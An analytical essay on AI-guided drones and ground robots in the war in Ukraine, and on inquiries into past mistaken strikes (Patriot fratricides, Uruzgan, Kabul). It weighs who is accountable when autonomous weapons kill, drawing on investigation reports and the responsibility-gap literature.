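Terminal guidance is meant to keep a drone on target when it loses its link to the pilot. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. The drone's computer then looks for the marked shape in each new camera image and steers to keep it in the centre, even if the link fails. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) calls this stage the "last mile" and says that both armies use AI for it in several drone models. A person still chooses the target, so such a drone is not an autonomous weapon.

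But the pilot has to choose earlier. Suppose a jammer cuts the link 500 metres from a lorry and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour. The pilot has to decide before the last 18 seconds of flight. If the camera sees 100 degrees across and its picture is 1,280 pixels wide, a seven-metre lorry fills about 7 pixels at 500 metres and 38 at 100 metres. The pilot therefore approves the attack while the lorry is still a smudge on the screen. By the time the camera could show a red cross on the roof, nobody can call off the attack. A jammer that reached a kilometre would force the decision at twice the distance, so the enemy partly determines how well a pilot can see the target before committing.

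A better camera on the reconnaissance drone can make up for some of this, which makes the navigator's work more important. But the camera doesn't help if a child steps into the road ten seconds after the link fails.

Before drones had terminal guidance, jamming ended most attacks. This was an unintended safeguard, since a drone that lost contact with its pilot rarely hit its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot can still cancel the lock or steer away while the link holds, but if jamming cuts the link, the drone continues its attack and the pilot can no longer call it off.

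Tracking software probably has a mixed effect on pilots' skill. Hitting a moving vehicle by hand takes a lot of practice, so software that does it should make a novice useful sooner. But the software can lose the vehicle and follow a shadow or a tree instead, and a pilot who seldom flies the last stretch by hand may lack the skill to correct it, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

Guidance should reduce the whole crew's workload per hit. If it raised the share of drones that hit from 30% to 60% (invented figures), thirty hits would take 50 drones instead of 100. The armourer would arm half as many charges and the driver would carry half as many drones. But a commander short of infantry might well ask for sixty hits instead, and the crew would still have to prepare 100 drones.

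Some drones trail a thin optical fibre that carries video and commands where jamming blocks radio. The pilot can therefore still change his mind until impact, although the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag.

Full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy to finish an attack, navigate or avoid collisions. Accounts differ on Ukraine's interceptors, which chase incoming drones. The article describes one model, Octopus, as built to attack without a person approving each interception. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June that the operator of its new generation of interceptors selects the target and orders the attack, and the drone then guides itself (Outlook India, 2026). The two accounts may describe different models, or the ministry may prefer the more reassuring description.

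The Cipher Brief describes a greater risk before takeoff, when people approve the targets. Avengers, a Ukrainian program that searches drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. People still validate the targets, but the article warns that exhausted analysts will approve whatever appears. The total workload is manageable. At one minute each, 12,000 checks take 200 hours, or five people working 40-hour weeks. At five minutes each, they take 25 people. The more likely problems are that targets arrive in bursts and that an army short of frontline soldiers will not spare 25 people to review footage.

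### Hunting the operators

Russia's special drone unit, Rubicon, hunts Ukrainian drone crews well behind the front. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. The article does not name the brigades, give the number of operators or separate the dead from the wounded, and a brigade pleading for help has no reason to understate its losses. Still, targeting crews makes military sense because a good pilot takes months to train, while a factory can replace a drone for a few hundred dollars.

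Losses like these help to explain why Ukraine wants autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister until the summer of 2026, said the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". He first wanted operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually drones that needed no operators. Ukraine is also short of soldiers. The Cipher Brief reports that front-line units have 50 to 60% of the people they should have, and some have 30%.

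Controlling the drones from a distant city would split the crew, much as the American air force splits its Reaper crews. The pilot and navigator could leave the front, but somebody would still have to drive the drones forward, arm them and set up the antennas. If a four-person crew became two at the front and two in Kyiv, Rubicon would have half as many people to hunt, but killing those two could stop as many flights as killing all four would have before. The plan also requires a long communications link that the enemy can attack. Full autonomy would remove the need for a pilot in either place, but the armourer would still have to work at the front.

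A pilot in Kyiv would presumably sleep better than one in a cellar five kilometres from the front, but would lose some local knowledge, such as which farmhouses still have families in them.

### The robot that held a position for 45 days

The best-known Ukrainian ground robot is the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle about the size of a ride-on mower with a heavy machine gun. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025), a report from the Ukrainian military's news agency, says that one of these robots held a position for 45 consecutive days and stopped every Russian attempt to break through. Operators from the unit NC13 controlled it from a shelter throughout, although the robot is often described as an autonomous fighter. The unit reported no casualties. The gunner aims manually and software corrects the aim, according to the manufacturer's description in Adevărul's *Cum a ținut un robot al armatei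 ucrainene linia frontului*.

Every two days the robot drove back to a crew about four kilometres from the front, who recharged it, serviced the gun and reloaded. Charter 97 (2026), citing an interview Zinkevych gave to Business Insider, reported that this took about four hours at first and two after the unit bought more batteries. Better software would not have saved those two hours. Over 45 days that makes about 22 visits and 44 to 88 hours, so the position was without its robot for 4 to 8% of the time. The share is higher if those hours exclude the drive, which takes more than half an hour each way at the robot's top speed of 7 kilometres an hour.

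Other people used drones to watch the area continuously and pass targets to the robot's operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026).

Zinkevych told The Telegraph that the positions would normally have needed three to six soldiers, according to Antena 3's *Soldații ruși, ținuți șase săptămâni la distanță de o ”armă secretă”*. A rough count suggests that the robot needed about as many people. Keeping someone at the controls around the clock takes three operators on eight-hour shifts, and if the service crew also had three people, the total would be six. The surveillance drones don't change the comparison, because they would have been useful to infantry too. But the service crew worked for only a few hours every two days and could have looked after several robots. None of the six had to sit in a trench within rifle range, and if the Russians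 had destroyed the robot, the unit would have lost a machine that costs less than $30,000.

Operators use game controllers, and an NC13 officer told United24, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, that anyone who has played video games can drive and shoot almost immediately. Verkkouutiset's *Robotti piti kiinni etulinjan asemista yli 40 päivää* reported that he considered careful planning and preparation the hardest part of the job.

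The same interview casts some doubt on the headline. A platoon leader called Frank said his orders were to reinforce the infantry, and that small groups of Russians were advancing on Ukrainian defensive positions. There may have been no people at the robot's firing point, but infantry seem to have been nearby. An interview Zinkevych gave to the manufacturer, relayed in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, uses the plural "deployments". TechRadar's *'Not 300 but almost'* (2026) dates the stand to the summer of 2025, whereas The Telegraph's account includes snow. The accounts may have merged several missions into one.

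The robot carries 300 rounds, which a gun of this type can fire in well under a minute. With one reload every two days, it can only have fired in short bursts and must have spent most of its time waiting. That fits attacks by small groups. Zinkevych also said that the Russians never realised a robot was there and never hit it. If so, the mission is good evidence that a remotely controlled gun can guard a quiet stretch of front for weeks, but weak evidence of how it would fare against an enemy who knows about the robot and sends a drone to destroy it or jams its control link.

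NC13's claim to have saved 6,000 lives needs similar care. Zinkevych means that robots replaced 6,000 people on combat missions. Most of those people would have survived, as soldiers on most missions do. He gives the example of a dugout that two exploding robots destroyed in place of up to eight soldiers. The unit counted more than 400 strikes in nine months. At eight soldiers per strike, 400 strikes would account for 3,200 people, so the rest of the 6,000 must come from larger assaults, defensive shifts or generous counting.

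Supply runs are a bigger part of ground robots' work than fighting. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that total for August 2026, counting supply, evacuation and combat missions. The Lowy Institute cites a soldier whose unit drove one supply robot for 88.5 hours over 18 trips in a month, or nearly five hours a trip. If that were typical, 25,000 missions would take about 123,000 hours of driving a month. With one operator per robot, each driving for 200 hours a month, the army would need more than 600 operators, plus people to load and repair the machines. The robots would still be worthwhile if each trip spared several soldiers a walk under enemy drones.

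Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the corps that includes NC13, has argued that robots could reduce the need for front-line infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026. He did not claim that the army as a whole would need fewer people.

### The June claim about ten drones

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent the ten quadcopters, the same swarm that Castellanos-Jankiewicz described, towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a one-off test. The drones then searched for and attacked targets without any connection to a person.

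The ten drones had no connection to send video, so nobody watched the attacks. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and inferred that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck. The area was one of the most heavily shelled in Ukraine, so unless somebody had filmed the same ground just before the test, artillery or another drone could have done the damage. It is also unclear from Kokhanovskyy's account what most of the ten drones hit, if anything.

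He also has an interest in the claim being believed. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which treats the story as unproven, notes that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones. But as a manufacturer, he takes some risk by telling reporters about a test that his country's rules would now forbid. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* partly supports the claim. It reports, apparently on Fedorov's word, that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers autonomously as early as 2024. However, Fedorov championed autonomy while in office and may have meant the same test.

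If the account is true, people chose the area, launched the drones, switched them to autonomous mode and counted the dead. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw. An order like that can match a commander's intent only where there are no civilians, prisoners or friendly patrols. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping a human in the loop works better. Either that result or the ban would explain why nobody repeated the test.

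### The July strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second case is better. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone shaped like an aircraft, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

Kramer reported the conclusions of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They believe that people programmed the drone to fly to that particular station and that software on board was to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. Several findings support this:

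- The drone had a camera but no antenna, and it flew in a group of about six from which the defenders detected no radio signals.
- The drones carried Jetson Orin minicomputers made by Nvidia, which can run image-recognition software and cost a few hundred dollars.
- The computer held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course.
- Its code listed the kinds of objects the software had learned to recognise and attack. The Russians had not encrypted it, so investigators could read it.

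The first three findings do not settle whether the drone chose its own target. A drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either, and a computer that compares landmarks may do nothing else. The case for onboard targeting therefore depends mainly on the code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian officials' description. The officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that those contained its minicomputers. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) pointed out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drones choose their own targets. Ukraine has good reason to publicise a Russian autonomous weapon with an American chip, because it wants tighter export controls.

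Even if the officials are right about the software, it may not have selected a target before the crash. The drone hit a wall on the way, and nobody has published a record showing that it had already picked out a tank. The three people may have died from a navigation error that a drone flying to fixed coordinates could also have made. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her description identifies the system the drone carried but not the function that failed.

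The software also had a narrower choice than in the June claim. Someone on the Russian side picked a civilian petrol station, and the drone only had to find its most flammable part. A pilot watching the video might have pulled up over the apartment building, but would not necessarily have spared the people at the pumps, because the order was to attack a place where civilians buy fuel, and better supervision would not have corrected that intent.

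The drones had no pilots, but people still had to collect the terrain pictures, train the software to recognise propane tanks, load both into each drone and launch the drones in waves. Because the drones had no antenna, nobody could call them off after launch, and they sent back no pictures. Their makers had to learn the results from Ukrainian news reports or from other aircraft. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. If this works, people in Russia will have to retrain the software on pictures of the sheeting.

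## Investigations of accidents and mistaken strikes

Official investigators of a failed mission can order witnesses to answer, read the weapon's logs and examine the wreckage, which few reporters in Ukraine can do. Their findings on three cases show how a commander's intent can get lost among many people. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. In 2010 helicopters killed Afghan civilians whom a drone crew had watched for hours, and in 2021 a Reaper strike killed a family in Kabul. The Patriot comes close to being an autonomous weapon. In Afghanistan people picked the targets and decided to fire, so those strikes provide evidence about how people divide a decision, but little about machines that select targets.

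### The Patriot and the Tornado

At the start of the Iraq war, American commanders wanted the Patriot to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, describes how the aircraft's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the pilot began his descent. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and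 got no reply. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The inquiry board listed eight contributing factors. The third column of the table is an inference about which kind of work was most closely connected to each factor.

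| Factor | What the board found | Closest work |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known Iraqi threat | Software and data |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft | Command and legal advice |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | Training |
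| Isolated battery | Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Transport and communications |
| Patriot IFF procedures | Nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used | Communications |
| Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit did not display | Maintenance and design |
| Routes and airspace | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries | Mission planning |
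| Instructions to aircrew | Guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | Writing procedures |

The board called the battery "autonomous" to mean that it had no direct link to its headquarters, only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The firing crew had the least influence over most of the factors that led to the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft might have survived if somebody had loaded the missing codes or if a ship had arrived a week earlier.

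The American inquiry found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). American officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF, but five of the eight factors listed by the British board concerned the Patriot. A working IFF on the Tornado would have prevented the shot, and tighter classification criteria in the Patriot probably would have too. Naming only one of these problems as the cause therefore put the blame on one country's equipment.

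### The Patriot and the F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had reviewed the decision to fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, explains how this safeguard failed.

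On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier near Karbala, in central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the battalion's command centre also marked the contact as a missile. Seconds later a second battery reported the same missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the other units more confident, according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

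There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The two reports of a missile may therefore have had one cause. If two radars each give a false alarm once in a thousand cases, and their errors are independent, both will give one in the same case once in a million. If one fault affects both radars, the second alarm adds almost no evidence that the missile is real. The operators had no easy way to tell whether the reports were independent.

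The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But with the batteries in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire by itself, and the first one available did. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

The official summary says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas Hawley describes an order to make the launchers ready. Both versions could describe the same words, since an order to make the launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire. On Hawley's version, this is the closest of the three cases to an autonomous weapon departing from intent, because the machine's setting produced a result the director did not intend, and he either did not know or did not remember what the setting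 would do.

A spokeswoman for US Central Command told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted", but Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he could have terminated the engagement after launch. The Army may have rejected the recommendation. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair because the crew did what they were trained to do and the board already knew the outcome.

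### Crews trained to trust the system

The departure from intent began long before either launch. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s U.S. system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft hardly mattered. The Patriot operated in lower, crowded airspace, and its rules for classifying objects worked poorly on ambiguous ones. Hawley and colleagues advised against using the automatic mode on aircraft, and the Army's first guidance said the same. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles gave the Army great confidence in it.

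The Army then cut the training and experience of its crews. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown the computer could misclassify aircraft, but this knowledge did not reach the crews' training. Crews were told to trust the machine, and their training consisted largely of rote drills. An Army board called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". In automatic mode, operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement short of stopping it.

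The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automation bias, which is familiar from laboratory experiments, contributed to the problem, but in this case the Army had taught it to the crew.

The training was more dangerous because there were far more friendly flights than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board reported that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The two friendly aircraft shot down amounted to one per 20,500 sorties, but they were 2 of the 11 engagements by American Patriots, or 18%. Had there been 900 enemy missiles, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of engagements. The automatic protocol suited the heavy missile attack it was designed for, and nobody had adjusted it for a war in which nearly everything in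 the sky was friendly. Some accounts give three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements because they include an American F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him.

An earlier Patriot failure came from the software support behind the crews. In February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but its stored value for a tenth was roughly a ten-millionth of a second too small. After 100 hours running continuously, or 3.6 million counts, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. Specialists had already written a correction, but *Machine Failing* explains that they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for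 so long without restarting it. Nobody close enough to both groups noticed that crews were doing so.

*Machine Failing* blames the Pentagon's process for buying software, in which soldiers don't try a system until it is nearly finished and expensive to change. This explanation fits the Patriot well, but the trainers and commanders who knew of the faults and fielded the weapon anyway are still to blame.

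The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force went further and took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The Army later taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are bad at staying alert for rare errors, and similar incidents still occurred in tests whenever events departed from the script. More human control is a weak remedy unless operators get much more practice and have enough time to act, which they may not have against a ballistic missile.

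### Uruzgan, February 2010

According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), helicopters took off at 2:45 a.m. on 21 February 2010 for an American special forces operation in Uruzgan, in southern Afghanistan. The team's commander wanted to keep insurgents from reinforcing the fighters near the village of Khod. His superior, General Stanley McChrystal, called protecting the Afghan people the most important mission.

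The Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians* reported that three vehicles carrying more than thirty civilians appeared on a road about seven miles away. An armed AC-130 aircraft was watching them, but by 5:30 it was nearly out of fuel. A Predator crew at Creech in Nevada kept following the convoy. Analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat room, and the Predator crew passed it on by radio.

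The analysts reported possible children. The cockpit transcript, released later, shows that crew members doubted this and complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. Later messages described an adolescent instead. A radio operator with the ground team replied that a boy of twelve or thirteen with a weapon was just as dangerous. The warning was lost without anyone having to lie, because each of the several people it passed through made it slightly easier to ignore.

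The ground commander ordered the attack, and Army helicopters hit the convoy with missiles and rockets. The crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing of the kind women wore. By then they had killed up to 23 people and injured 12 others.

The departure from McChrystal's intent began when commanders assumed the convoy was carrying reinforcements before anybody knew who was in it. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, argues that from then on people looked for evidence that would make a strike permissible: weapons, men of military age, and movement that could count as an attempt to outflank the team. In his view, they treated the legal conditions as a checklist to complete and never seriously considered that the passengers might not be insurgents, though he doesn't accuse them of knowingly misdescribing civilians.

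Those conditions worked much like a target profile, but the people involved in the Uruzgan strike could have asked what the profile was for, which the river drones could not. Holder's claim about the crew's reasoning is an interpretation, and he wrote it for Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter limits on weapons. The claim is consistent with the official finding that the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force.

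*U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010) reports that Major General Timothy McHale's inquiry found failures beyond the drone crew's inaccurate reporting. Command posts in Afghanistan had failed to analyse the situation or give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles posed no threat. The commander had waited for several hours but still did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or which way they were going.

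McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and gave two junior officers a milder written admonishment. The drone crew belonged to the Air Force, so he asked the Air Force to investigate them. Discipline in a joint operation therefore depends partly on who has authority over whom. The US Air Force (2010) responded with a statement that listed its crew's failures last, after those of the ground forces and the operations centres.

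### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, American commanders wanted to stop a second bombing, which intelligence reports linked to a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

Drones followed one such car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and spent the day picking up colleagues and filling containers with water. The people watching mistook one of his stops for an Islamic State hideout and the containers for explosives. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, the commander of the unit that controlled such strikes authorised an attack, and a Reaper fired one missile. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine relatives, seven of them children. Officers then treated a second explosion as proof that the car had carried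 a bomb, though a propane tank may have caused it.

The commander intended to hit a bomber. The strike began to depart from that intent when the watchers matched the car to the intelligence, because everything Ahmadi did afterwards looked to them like preparation for an attack. The missile hit the car the commander had chosen, so a more accurate weapon or better flying by its crew would not have helped.

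General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the error on 17 September, a week after a New York Times investigation retraced Ahmadi's day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the case and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but Said thought anyone not looking for the child could easily miss it.

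Said recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the others' assumptions. After the Patriot and Uruzgan incidents, too, the main remedies were closer oversight and better training. Inquiries tend to add work, since a recommendation to do less after a fatal error would probably be unpopular. A designated sceptic could also help the people planning an autonomous weapon's use, but only before launch.

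In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin followed the advice of two senior commanders and did not discipline anyone. Documents that The New York Times obtained by suing the military and described in 2023 showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, while officials were slow to say so in public.

The inquiry into the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, does not appear to have published findings on what each person did. Until it does, the case cannot show whether people, software or old target data led to the attack.

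### Crashes of remotely piloted aircraft

Crashes are common enough to analyse statistically. Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006), in *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, examined 221 American military mishaps from 1994 to 2003. They coded each report for the operator's error and for the working conditions, supervision and organisational factors behind it. Human factors contributed to 133 of the mishaps, or 60%. Operators' errors were associated with the controls and displays and with mental demands such as attention in the Air Force, but more with organisation and teamwork in the Army.

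The share of accidents involving human error varies greatly between aircraft. Williams (2004), a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, put it at 21% to 68% for the military types he compared, and mechanical or electrical failure played a larger part for most of them. Wild, Murray and Baxter (2016) reviewed 152 accidents and incidents involving mostly civil drones and traced about 64% to technical problems. Those aircraft were often smaller and cheaper than a Predator, so the two reviews do not show that human error declined.

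A high share of crashes involving human factors can be a sign of better machines. Suppose 60 of 100 crashes involve human factors and 40 are purely mechanical. If better engines prevent 30 of the mechanical crashes, the human share rises from 60% to 86%, although people make no more mistakes.

The categories also overlap. In 2006 an American border-patrol Predator crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console froze, as consoles of that kind had done repeatedly in the preceding months. The pilot moved to the camera operator's console but skipped the step of matching the levers. The lever that had adjusted the camera now controlled the fuel, and it was in the cut-off position. The engine stopped, the aircraft shut down equipment to save power, and the satellite link failed. A coder could justifiably attribute the crash to operator error, bad interface design or a maintenance problem,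 and record the lost link as a consequence.

The Washington Post's *When Drones Fall from the Sky* (Whitlock, 2014) counted more than 400 large American military drones lost in major accidents since 2001. In over a quarter of the cases it examined, the communications link had failed around the time of the crash. An autonomous weapon can keep flying without a link, which removes one cause of crashes, but it may also keep attacking, which no crash database would record. The strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul would not count as mishaps either, because every aircraft returned safely.

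### Failures without a comparison

Inquiries are unusually good at reconstructing a sequence of events but much weaker at establishing which events caused the outcome. Suppose investigators find that crews dismissed a doubt before nine of ten mistaken strikes. This habit would explain little if crews also dismissed doubts before nine of ten sound strikes, but it would be a strong clue if they did so before only one in ten. Investigators seldom examine sound strikes, so they usually cannot tell which is the case.

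Hindsight makes this harder. A reviewer who knows that children died will search each frame for a child, but the crew had hours of video to watch without that knowledge.

The organisation under investigation usually runs the inquiry. McHale was a deputy commander in the force he investigated, and Said was an Air Force general reviewing a strike by a type of drone that the Air Force flies. Insiders can obtain classified recordings and know which questions to ask, and McHale severely criticised his own side's command posts. But they tend to focus on the people most directly involved in firing. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the Pentagon's 153-page report on the USS Vincennes, the Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The report never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

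Researchers who look for deeper causes also favor particular explanations. Hawley, an Army insider, had warned about Patriot automation since 1992, and the shootdowns proved him right. *Machine Failing* sets out to show that procurement matters, and it selects three accidents in which it did. It also includes a success, the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers worked closely with its users. This case begins to provide the missing comparison with successful systems, although planning an airlift is very different from operating a missile battery.

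Holder asks armed forces to release transcripts and video of strikes that went ahead without apparent trouble. Researchers could then count how often an analyst's warning reached the crew and how often the crew held fire because of it.

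## Law, ethics and surveys of blame: who is accountable

Investigators can establish who did what before a mistaken attack, but that does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. Some philosophers think that nobody may deserve it when the weapon is autonomous. Lawyers have many ways to hold the people involved with a weapon legally responsible, but the gravest charges require that a person intended the wrong or knew it would result, and most of the people behind a failed mission did neither.

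### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) begins with ordinary machines. Because the operating manual describes what the machine will do, an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility passes to the manufacturer. For example, a man whose candle burns down his house is solely responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded.

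Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory undermine this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Nobody instructed it to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings. A machine that learns by trial and error must make errors, so an error does not prove that anyone built it badly.

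Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. In his example, an intelligent weapon knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He rules out the programmer, the commander and the machine as people or things to blame, and the argument extends easily to the operator:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
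2. The programmer could not foresee what a weapon that makes its own choices would do. If she warned the buyers of this, she was not negligent either.
3. The commander ordered the mission but did not control the weapon's choice of target.
4. The operator may have had no link to the weapon, or no time to use it.
5. The machine cannot take the blame, because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer.
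6. Therefore, in some cases, nobody deserves the blame.

Sparrow adds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death. He considers this the least respect an army owes its enemies, whose families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He argues that using a weapon is wrong if nobody can answer for the deaths it causes. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not fully control but are too young to be held responsible for those choices.

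The argument is weaker for weapons that exist today. Sparrow himself accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like artillery, whose users accept responsibility for shells that go astray. The river drones do not learn in flight, so if they hit the milk tanker, the cause is probably a profile, map or order that a person prepared. The practical difficulty is finding that person among a dozen and deciding whether several small mistakes amount to a serious fault by anyone.

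### Answering for the decision to launch

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the third step. He argues that commanders do control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and can therefore be responsible as commanders. For example, a commander can ensure that drones kill nobody by leaving them in their boxes.

This makes her responsible for taking a risk, which may be less than the victims' families want. Suppose two commanders launch identical, well-tested drones with the same settings on similar roads, and one drone hits an ambulance. If blame depends on control and foresight, both commanders deserve the same amount because they took the same risk, and they may deserve none if that risk was reasonable.

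Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted children and armed them, and its leader, Joseph Kony, is clearly responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone unfit to use it is negligent, much like letting a learner driver take the car out alone. This argument is convincing for an unfit weapon, but it does not settle who is responsible when a good weapon fails once in ten thousand attacks.

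Simpson and Müller use the idea of a "tolerance level", the reliability an engineered system must have, morally or legally. An engineer must build a bridge to a set standard, an official must check it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses within those limits, at least one of them is responsible. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is. For weapons, public authorities would set the standard, engineers would meet it, and commanders would stay within the conditions it covers.

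They propose two tests for the standard. The weapon must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Suppose human soldiers wrongly attack three civilians for every hundred combatants. A weapon that wrongly attacks two passes the first test but fails the second if engineers could have built a weapon that wrongly attacks only one. If one is the lowest achievable number, an army may use the weapon that achieves it, and nobody is to blame for that death.

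Simpson and Müller concede a gap, although a smaller one than Sparrow's. Somebody may still owe compensation, as a drug company may for a rare side effect. Their standard also depends on whether testers can measure the error rate in the conditions where the weapon will fight, and that rate changes as the enemy changes disguises. The state that wants the weapon would probably do the measuring, on behalf of foreign civilians who have no say.

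### Assigning responsibility beforehand

Armies could also close the responsibility gap by having a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Champagne and Tonkens suggest this in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* and call it a "blank check". Victims' families would at least know whom to hold responsible. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty, and prosecutors would still have to prove an offence. Few good officers would volunteer if the penalty were severe, and a trivial penalty would make the promise mean little.

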